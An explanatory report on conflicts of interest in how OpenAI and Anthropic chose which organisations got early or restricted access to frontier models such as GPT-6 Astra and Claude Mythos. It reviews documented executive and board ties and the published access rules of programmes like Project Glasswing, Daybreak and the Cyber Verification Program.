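# Conflicts of interest in early access to frontier AI models: which rules would stop executives favouring their own networks

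## Early access to AI models and when granting it becomes a conflict of interest

Early access is the use of an AI model that its maker grants to selected outsiders before general release. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies can build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies usually release a new model in stages, first to their own staff, then to outside testers, then to chosen customers, and finally to the public. In 2026 both companies also ran restricted-access programmes, which reserved some models or abilities for approved organisations with no date for general release.

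Someone at the company decides who gets early access to a model. If that person owns shares in one of the candidate organisations, used to work there or has a brother on its staff, they have a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest or loyalty could sway a decision they make for the company. How much such conflicts matter depends on how access works and what recipients stand to gain.

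### From staff to public

A company's employees get access to a model first, in a stage called internal deployment. Definitions of this stage differ on whether it can include outsiders, which matters for favouritism. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites one definition that covers systems open to a company's employees and possibly a few external experts it selects, and another, from Meta, that covers only Meta personnel. Under the wider definition, a company can give a few outsiders access and still call the model internal. Management decides who gets access, and outsiders see little of what happens at this stage, so the account of internal safeguards in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, is openly speculative. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies can use internal models to build later ones, so choices at this stage help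 determine what the public gets and when.

Outside safety testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards while the company can still change the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites testers, has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and reviews and approves what they publish about a model that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, whatever their results, and some decline. The document does not identify who chooses the testers.

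The group varies in size. For o3, a 2025 reasoning model, OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK government AI safety institutes and with private evaluators including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For the earlier GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers had unfinished versions for several months before launch, according to OpenAI's report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI has also taken applications at least once, through *Early access for safety testing*, an open call to safety and security researchers with a deadline of 10 January 2025.

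*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compared the research-access programmes that a set of African evaluation projects had used and found that none offered long-term access that renews automatically. Anthropic's programme for external researchers, for example, requires a new application for each project. Researchers who want to continue their work must therefore get the company's approval again, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides.

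Some customers also get a model before launch. OpenAI began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes praise from firms that had evidently already used it. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, referred to its "early testing". The trading firm Jane Street reported results on its own coding benchmarks and on tests of trading intuition. OpenAI did not explain on the page how it had chosen these firms. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got access first on release day, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days.

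With restricted access, unlike early access, the wait has no announced end. Since April 2026, for example, Project Glasswing has given chosen organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to offer to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI instead restricted part of a model, reserving Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of "alpha testers", with a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

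Who grants access also varies. For a safety test it is probably a researcher or a policy team. For a restricted model it may be a salesperson. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal notes site mythos.one and so a weak source, cites Anthropic's documentation as directing organisations that want Mythos 5.1 to their account team at Anthropic, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. Government officials have sometimes had a role too. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be approving access "customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI said publicly that this should not become the long-term default.

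Special access can remain an advantage after a model's general release. Anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan or a developer account can use Astra, but the public version refuses to write a proof-of-concept attack for a software flaw. An organisation with special access may therefore get a better version as well as earlier access.

### What a head start is worth

In 2019, early access to a model offered little more than material for a news story. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full model and its source code for fear of misuse. It let a few news outlets try a demo, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, then the full model months after the announcement, according to Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

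The gains in 2026 are commercial, including a lead over competitors in building products. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said it was putting Astra into Devin on launch day. A rival that first saw the model on 3 September could only begin that work then. OpenAI did not disclose how long Cognition had had the model.

Early access also gives companies that make or run software time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similarly powerful tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme. Some of these fixes help others too, because a repair to the Linux kernel protects everyone who runs Linux. But a repair to a bank's private systems protects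 that bank and its customers, and an early look at a model's trading ability helps nobody outside the firm.

Early access can also include free use. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, to cover eleven outside launch partners and more than forty other organisations. If Anthropic split the full amount evenly, which it did not promise to do, each would get a little under $2 million. After the preview, participants pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. At the output price, $2 million would buy about 16 billion tokens.

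Advance knowledge of a model can be worth money even to someone who never uses the model. In March 2026, Fortune revealed that Mythos existed after Anthropic mistakenly left a draft blog post open to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, then fell by between 5% and 11%. She attributed the fall to investors' fear that AI would reduce demand for security products. That fear had already surfaced a month earlier, when Anthropic launched a different security tool, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide to the value of knowing about Mythos early. Anyone who had known in time could have sold shares before the fall, though Nolan reported no such trading. In April, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks became Glasswing launch partners,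 which put them among the first companies to get the model.

Testers can also influence what a company does with a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it asked outside reviewers to criticise its method for estimating the worst misuse, and it changed the method in response. When assessing whether to release GPT-5, it also considered experts' scores of how far the model could help a novice with dangerous biology. The company still makes the final decision, however. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. It is harder to trace how much early customers can steer a model towards their own needs, because companies publish less about what customers ask for than about safety testing.

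Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). They were complaining about government officials, but the complaint applies equally to a company executive who decides who gets access without published criteria.

### Four kinds of tie

The executive who hands out access may be connected to a recipient in several ways, and each leaves different traces.

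- Money: an executive approves early access for a start-up in which she, or a fund she has put money into, holds shares.
- Relationships: a head of research adds his sister's company, or the firm he left two years ago, to the list of testers.
- Company-level ties: an AI company lets in the cloud provider that supplies its computers, or one of its own large investors, ahead of that firm's rivals.
- Hoped-for future benefit: a vice-president who plans to join a venture fund next year gives access to companies that the fund owns.

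Shareholdings are usually recorded somewhere, even if the public cannot see the record, but friendships are not, and the people who run AI companies often knew each other long before they competed. A Wall Street Journal account in To Vima describes how Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who later founded Anthropic with others, shared a group house in San Francisco in 2016. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, visited as a friend of Daniela's from their time at the payments company Stripe. These links are not evidence of favouritism, but they show why a rule that covers only shareholdings would miss many potential conflicts. So would a rule limited to "related persons" under US securities rules, which covers directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their immediate families, but not friends or former colleagues as such.

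Company-level ties differ from personal ones because an executive who looks after a big customer may be doing their job, with no private gain. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners, and their cloud platforms also offer Mythos Preview to participants. That overlap may simply reflect how much of the world's software runs on their machines. Company-level ties become a concern when a company has announced a public purpose, such as protecting critical software, and a commercial link influences selection at the expense of that purpose. The tie also becomes personal if the executive's bonus or shares depend on the deal.

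Conflicts of interest are hardest to detect when an executive grants access in the hope of a future benefit. There may be no contract, payment or shareholding when the decision is made, so the hope becomes apparent only if a job offer follows.

### A condition, and not yet misconduct

A person has a conflict of interest as soon as they must make a decision that could benefit someone they have a personal tie to, whatever they then decide. Suppose a safety lead must pick five security firms to receive a restricted model, and her brother is an engineer at the firm that any sensible ranking would put first. She has a conflict, though the company may still be right to choose that firm. Having the conflict is not misconduct, but concealing the tie, breaking a company rule by taking part in the decision, or favouring a relative's firm over better candidates would be.

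Only the last of these is cronyism, which means giving someone a benefit because of a personal tie when they would not have qualified under the stated criteria. If a company has no stated criteria, an outsider will struggle to show that a friend's firm got access without merit, and an honest executive will struggle just as much to show that the firm deserved it.

An accuser has to show that the executive had a tie to the recipient, that the executive took part in the choice, formally or informally, and that the recipient was weaker than the rejected candidates. But the conflict remains even if the executive's brother's firm finds hundreds of flaws, because the company never learns what an unrelated firm would have found.

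### The case for using networks

Executives have good reasons to begin with people they know. An unreleased model is a secret that can move share prices. OpenAI has also given cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions without the usual safeguards, and has let others read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning behind its answers. Giving such access to the wrong person is difficult to undo. Familiar testers also know whom to call when something breaks, and people who have worked with the developers before may find it easier to tell them that their model is bad.

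Speed is the strongest argument for choosing early users without an application process. Anthropic justified Glasswing by saying it expected similar abilities to spread soon to people who would misuse them, and a company that believes this will not want to spend the first month reading applications. Urgency can explain a quick round of phone calls in April, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the same list in October. By then, Anthropic had set up three tiers of access for which security teams could apply.

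The other arguments are reasons to choose testers the developer can trust, but those testers need not be friends. Non-disclosure agreements and security controls apply equally to strangers and old colleagues. A friend may soften bad news, but so may a tester who hopes to be invited again. A developer's network can also include both evaluators whose work he knows and people he knows personally. His colleagues can check the record of an evaluator he invites because its last few reports were careful, but they have to take his word for it if he invites a former flatmate's company because he is sure they are good people.

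## Documented conflicts among AI company executives and directors

The publicly known conflicts at AI companies mostly involve investments and board seats, because these appear in securities filings and announcements. Several concern firms that use the company's models, so the same person had a duty to the AI company and a reason to want its customer to do well. None of the evidence shows that a firm got early access because of a personal tie.

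### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund at the end of 2021 to invest in young AI companies. The fund legally belonged to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI marketed it much like a corporate venture arm, the unit through which a large company buys stakes in start-ups, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Altman raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions himself. NDTV reported that these investors, including Microsoft, put in $175 million and OpenAI put in nothing.

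Sam Altman gave up ownership and control of the OpenAI Startup Fund in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission dated 29 March 2024. Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, took over. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. OpenAI said Altman had held legal control only temporarily, to get the fund running as quickly as possible. Quartz quoted the company as saying the arrangement "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

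The SEC filing is firm evidence for the change of control. The claim that Altman had no financial interest comes from OpenAI, which had its own reasons to say so. But even if he stood to gain nothing, he had a conflict of loyalty. As general partner, he ran the fund on behalf of the limited partners who supplied its money, and OpenAI was not one of them. If he had given one of the fund's start-ups a new model three months before its rivals got it, any rise in the start-up's value would have gone to Microsoft and the other investors, while OpenAI would have gained only a stronger customer. An executive who has picked a start-up also has some pride in its success.

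Harvey, a legal AI firm that the fund invested in under Hathaway, tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch. Under Hathaway, the fund also invested in the coding tool Cursor, the language-learning app Speak and Ambience Healthcare.

This is a company-level tie, as Altman had given up the fund more than two years before Astra came out. Harvey sells AI to lawyers, so OpenAI may have invited it simply to learn how the model handles legal work. To find out whether the investment helped Harvey get access, an outsider would need to know which of its competitors had asked for Astra and when each got it. A similar question arises for Anthropic, because some of its Glasswing partners are also its investors.

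### Two OpenAI directors with companies that bought from it

Malay Mail (2023) reported that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was leaving OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. He had invested in OpenAI and advised it since its founding in 2015. He was also a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, including Tome, the maker of a presentation generator. Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was working on technology similar to OpenAI's.

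In his post announcing the decision, Hoffman wrote that he had begun to wonder whether his seat might look as if it was leading to "differential economic advancement". He was worried people would think the companies he backed were doing better because he was a director. He also wrote that OpenAI and its board had been very careful to avoid conflicts up to then, as NECN reported. His public statement is very strong evidence of the tie, but it is also the evidence that no company had benefited from it, and he was not a neutral witness on that point.

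Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gives another account of why Hoffman left. It cited unnamed people familiar with the situation, who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to go and was adamant about it. Semafor published the story in November 2023, in the few days when Altman was out of his job, and anonymous accounts given during a power struggle deserve some caution. If the account is right, a director with outside AI interests left at the insistence of a chief executive who was then the legal owner of a fund that invested in AI start-ups.

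Hoffman lost his vote at OpenAI when he resigned, but he still had his investments and his long acquaintance with the people who ran the company. He also remained on the board of Microsoft, which was building its own Copilot AI assistants. Meyer (2023) discussed his position in a December Fortune article on AI conflicts in the boardrooms of large technology companies. Corporate governance experts told Meyer that some of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley should step down from boards because of such conflicts.

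In November 2023, eight months after Hoffman left, OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days. As part of the settlement, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. He was then far along in preparing Sierra, a start-up that builds AI chatbots for businesses. Taylor launched Sierra in February 2024 with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, and $110 million from the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Benchmark.

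In *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*, Robison (2024) asked Taylor just before the launch whether his roles at OpenAI and Sierra conflicted. Taylor confirmed that Sierra was a customer of OpenAI, along with several of its competitors, but saw no inherent conflict.

His first reason was that the chair's job concerns governance, not day-to-day operations. A chairman is indeed unlikely to draw up the list of firms that test a new model, but the people who draw it up ultimately report to a chief executive whom the board can dismiss.

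He also argued that Sierra did not compete with OpenAI, because it made a product for businesses and was not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most tasks at least as well as people). Favouritism is a separate concern from competition, because a customer can benefit from early access to a model or a better price without competing with its supplier.

Taylor, who is OpenAI's chairman and also runs Sierra, said he could recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Recusal means staying out of a decision, including informal discussion of it, and it works best when the decision would otherwise reach the person recused. Suppose an OpenAI manager has to choose ten business customers to try an unreleased model. She knows that Taylor runs Sierra, so she could favour it without anyone asking her to, and there is no meeting for him to leave. To prevent this,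 Taylor would have to tell staff in advance that Sierra should get no special treatment, or OpenAI would have to let someone else handle every decision about Sierra.

Taylor described the tie himself, so it is not in doubt. In February 2024 he promised to recuse himself, but the interview includes no example of him keeping or breaking that promise. There is also no evidence that Sierra received a model before other customers.

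Ties to customers do not easily explain the different outcomes for Hoffman and Taylor. Hoffman's firm funded companies that bought from OpenAI, while Taylor ran one, Sierra, which is if anything a closer tie. Hoffman's stake in Inflection is a better explanation, since Inflection competed directly with OpenAI, whereas Sierra, by Taylor's account, did not. OpenAI also badly needed a chairman in November 2023, and Taylor said he took the role because he feared for the company's mission that weekend.

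### Mike Krieger and Figma

Anthropic hired Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, as its chief product officer in May 2024 to oversee product engineering, management and design (Anthropic, 2024). He later joined the board of Figma, a listed company that makes design software. Figma was a close partner of Anthropic and had built Claude into its products as an assistant, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma's board* (2026).

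Krieger resigned from Figma's board on 14 April 2026, after less than a year. On the same day, The Information reported that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, would include design tools that could compete with Figma's main product. Three days later, Anthropic launched Claude Design, a separate AI workspace for design. Figma stated in its filing that Krieger had not resigned because of any disagreement. Anochie (2026), in *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas*, argued that the timing suggested otherwise.

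The dates are well documented, but they show little about what Krieger did. Someone in his position could tell Figma which abilities were coming in the next Claude model, so that it could prepare its products, or pass Figma's plans to Anthropic, which was about to compete with it. The public evidence does not show that he did either.

Krieger's resignation date shows when his conflict ended, but when it began matters more here. Anthropic can hardly have conceived and built a design product in the three days after he left Figma's board, so his employer was probably working on a competitor to Figma for some of his time as a director. Judging how well the two companies handled the conflict would require knowing whether he was aware of that work and whether he stayed out of the relevant discussions at either company.

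The case also shows that a personal tie to an AI company does not always protect a partner. Having an Anthropic executive on its board did not spare Figma a competing Anthropic product. Figma's shares rose 5% after his exit became public, so investors did not treat the loss of the connection as a disaster.

### Favours to former employers

There is no publicly documented case of an executive at a leading AI company giving an unreleased model to a former employer. Such a favour would be unusually hard to detect, so the lack of documented cases is not strong evidence that none have occurred.

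To spot a conflict of interest, an outsider needs to know where the executive used to work and who received the model. The executive's past employers are usually listed on their professional profile, but the recipients are usually secret. OpenAI, for example, would not name Astra's alpha testers. The firms praising a new model on its launch page have agreed to appear there, so a firm that got the model as a favour could stay off the page.

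SEC filings recorded the Startup Fund's change of control and Krieger's departure, but no such filing records a phone call to an old colleague. Start-ups that lose out are also unlikely to complain because, unlike losing bidders for a public contract, they may not know that a model was being tested.

Employees who handle access are in the best position to notice a pattern of favouritism, but some may be afraid to speak. Researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested in 2026 about a contract clause that barred them from criticising the company for life, IBTimes UK reported in *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it had no exemption for whistleblowing.

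Google responded that it had dropped the restriction on former employees from the terms for new hires. An executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. But existing contracts did not change, and one employee told The Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause could intimidate people.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of a worker's agreement that would stop a "protected disclosure". To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and that it tends to show a certain kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. The DeepMind researchers were worried about warnings on AI risks, which can fit that description more easily than a favour to a former employer. An employee who exposed such a favour might be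 protected if the executive had broken a legal duty to the company, but might not be if he had broken only an internal policy or if there was no policy.

Google also said that staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels. This works for many complaints, but it works badly if the leader who receives the complaint also granted the favour.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that executives have not been handing models to their old firms on a large scale. AI companies leak a good deal. The Information obtained a memo from Altman to his staff about the release of GPT-5.6, and Semafor found people willing to talk about Hoffman's departure. If many employees had known of widespread favouritism, a reporter would probably have heard by now. A single invitation arranged between two friends could more easily go unreported, because few people would know about it and most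 of those would have no reason to think it improper.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI has acted when it believed staff had shared information without permission. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers. According to the CBS News article *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to confidential data handled company research, but it did not specify the information or how the researchers had mishandled it. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

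The three researchers give a different account. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m., yet the reasons they say they received were weak and differed from person to person. He concluded that the reasons were probably a pretext. He added that OpenAI later referred to a more serious breach of trust but would not say exactly what it was. Wiblin was relying on what the researchers said they had been told, and he wrote as a campaigner, in an essay urging people to put more pressure on AI companies. OpenAI was judging its own decision and withheld the details others would need to assess it. Neither account establishes what the researchers shared or whether it did any harm.

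The alleged conduct is close to what OpenAI does openly when it has outside safety organisations test its models. Sharing information with such an organisation can be a normal part of testing or a reason for dismissal, depending largely on whether someone with authority approved it.

A confidentiality rule does not stop people who are allowed to share information from sharing it for a bad reason. An executive with the authority to approve testers follows the procedure even if he invites a friend's company out of friendship, while a junior researcher who sends material to a friend at a safety organisation without approval breaks the rule even if she wants to make the model safer. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, and there is no evidence that any of its executives has used this authority to favour a friend. To prevent such favouritism, a company needs a rule on conflicts of interest,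 which OpenAI has.

Such a rule still needs someone to report a breach. The evidence would be confidential, and an employee who took it to a journalist could lose her job.

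## How restricted-access programmes choose who gets a model first

An executive can most easily favour a friend's firm when there are no written rules on who qualifies. In 2026 two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, ran large programmes for models with dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic drew up its own list of users in April and opened general applications for its best cybersecurity models only in October. OpenAI accepted applications from February but kept its strongest models for a smaller group within the programme. For a few weeks in June, the US government influenced both companies' lists.

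### Project Glasswing's first members

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It described the forty-odd further organisations as builders or maintainers of critical software and did not name them. That description fits far more organisations than Anthropic accepted. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. A firm left out in April could not tell whether it had fallen short of a standard or had never been considered.

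Maintainers of open-source software could apply through Claude for Open Source. Anthropic announced no equivalent for companies, so they made their case privately. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model. Lobbying favours firms that know whom to contact, though it is not improper in itself, since a hospital chain with a real need has to ask somehow. A security vendor whose founder once worked with an Anthropic executive could get a hearing the same day, while a regional water company might never reach anyone beyond the sales team.

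At least four of the eleven launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) have invested in Anthropic or publicly committed to do so. Their size may be reason enough to include them. A financial tie is more likely to matter in a close decision, such as which of two mid-sized security vendors gets the fortieth place, but Anthropic did not publish the names of participants of that kind.

By 22 May, about fifty Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla, which also tested the model, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic and its partners have reasons to speak well of Glasswing, but the figures are specific enough that the firms Anthropic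 chose probably had a use for the model.

### The June expansion

Anthropic first planned a smaller expansion in the spring, which would have added about 70 organisations for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company that it disagreed, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* bases this account on reports by The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, whose source was an unnamed administration official. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

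On 2 June it added about 150, more than twice the number that officials had reportedly opposed. Anthropic said it had first worked for several weeks with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not explain what had changed the officials' minds, or whether any of these groups had proposed or vetoed names. The existing partners' role matters because a security vendor that already had the model would have had a commercial reason to keep a rival waiting.

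The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries that had few places in April, including power, water, health care and communications. Before getting access, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which Anthropic did not list in the announcement. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That figure is the closest Anthropic came to a measurable standard before October. But it describes organisations Anthropic had already chosen, using its own estimates, and "most" allows for exceptions, so a hospital group with 20 million patients could not use it to argue that it should have been given access.

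### Washington's influence on the lists

NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

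The cause was a US export-control directive of 12 June, which barred everyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public). Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting off both models for everybody. The EU therefore lost access through a general ban, and Chatham House does not report any decision aimed at ENISA.

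The directive followed a warning from Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners. Jassy told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, PBS reported. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud platform and has invested in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, and there is no sign that Jassy gave the warning for commercial gain. Still, few other Glasswing members could have reached the White House so quickly.

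Access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it could supply the model to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which firms were included. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to The State of AI, a news site. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the restrictions altogether.

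Semafor also reported that US officials had been concerned about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials were therefore judging Anthropic's partners by a test that Anthropic had not published. It is unknown who first drafted the annex. If Anthropic supplied the names and the Commerce Department approved them, the company's executives still did most of the choosing.

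In the same week, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, some of them through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

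Altman's memo to OpenAI staff described officials as approving each customer, but in public OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, as quoted by Fortune (2026). An OpenAI executive could not have got a friend's company in alone if officials approved each firm, but OpenAI's own choices stood if it merely informed them. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's power to his employees.

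OpenAI publicly objected that government approval "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). The same objection applies, on a smaller scale, to the models OpenAI reserves for customers it has approved itself.

Government approval makes it harder for one person to arrange favouritism, but an official who sees only a company's nominees cannot tell which better candidates it left out. Officials also have friends and former employers whom they may favour, and firms that want access will lobby them.

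### Applications and exceptions at OpenAI

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks. In April it added higher tiers for people who could give further proof that they were legitimate defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also expanded the programme from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine software without its source code. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

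By August the programme had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, with two tiers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* called them Blue and Red. Blue is for routine defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research. Under OpenAI's rules in late November, individuals, companies and governments could apply for Blue, but individuals could not apply for Red.

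OpenAI weighs four factors: checks on identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It gives no thresholds or weights. The last factor favours firms with many customers, often for good reason. Sophos, which says it defends more than 625,000 organisations, announced that it had joined both OpenAI's partner programme and Glasswing. One flaw that Sophos catches may protect thousands of clients. But honest reviewers might well disagree about a consultancy with 30 clients and an excellent research record, and a reviewer who knew its founder could easily decide in its favour.

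OpenAI also says that some individuals "may have access as an exception" to Red, although individuals cannot apply for it. It does not explain who grants these exceptions or on what grounds. Since these people cannot apply, they probably came to OpenAI's attention some other way. That could be innocent, as with a well-known bug hunter who works alone, but it could also be through a personal tie to someone at the company.

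OpenAI says a commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access. That stops a salesperson from promising the model to a big customer, but "alone" leaves open whether spending improves a customer's chances.

Customers approved for a tier do not automatically get everything in it. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and offered it first to a limited number of Red customers, each of which needed separate approval, according to its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Blue members get the same safeguards as ordinary customers when they use GPT-6.2 Astra. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

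The contract may also deter small firms. Under OpenAI's terms for the programme, customers other than some government bodies must cover OpenAI's losses if a third party makes a claim over misuse of their access, and the usual cap on a customer's liability does not apply. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a three-person research firm.

Daybreak's application rules do not explain how users outside cybersecurity, such as Jane Street, got GPT-6 Astra before its launch, and no full list of those users is public.

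### Anthropic's October rules

Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models in two steps. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code for flaws, according to its announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that the tool was in public beta for customers on the Enterprise plan. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use Mythos and other models with fewer restrictions.

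The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are far more detailed than anything it published for Glasswing. They set out three tiers:

- Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers, who verify their identity and describe their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences, with up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.
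- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target date.

A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, can support a Red Team application with any one of several proofs, such as a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in attack techniques, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.

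Anyone can check most of this evidence in public registers, and Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. This makes favouritism harder because an executive trying to help a friend's unqualified firm would have to persuade a reviewer to overlook a missing certificate. Favouritism between qualified firms is still possible, since Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone who meets the listed requirements, and a reviewer could consider one application ahead of the others.

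Anthropic also announced that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the top tier of its new system. New applicants for that tier must show that they have authority to test critical systems and that Red Team Access does not meet their needs. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough on its own. Anthropic did not say whether Glasswing members had to meet the same requirements. If they did not, a firm that got in through a phone call in April kept the best access in October, while a rival with the same credentials had to apply from scratch.

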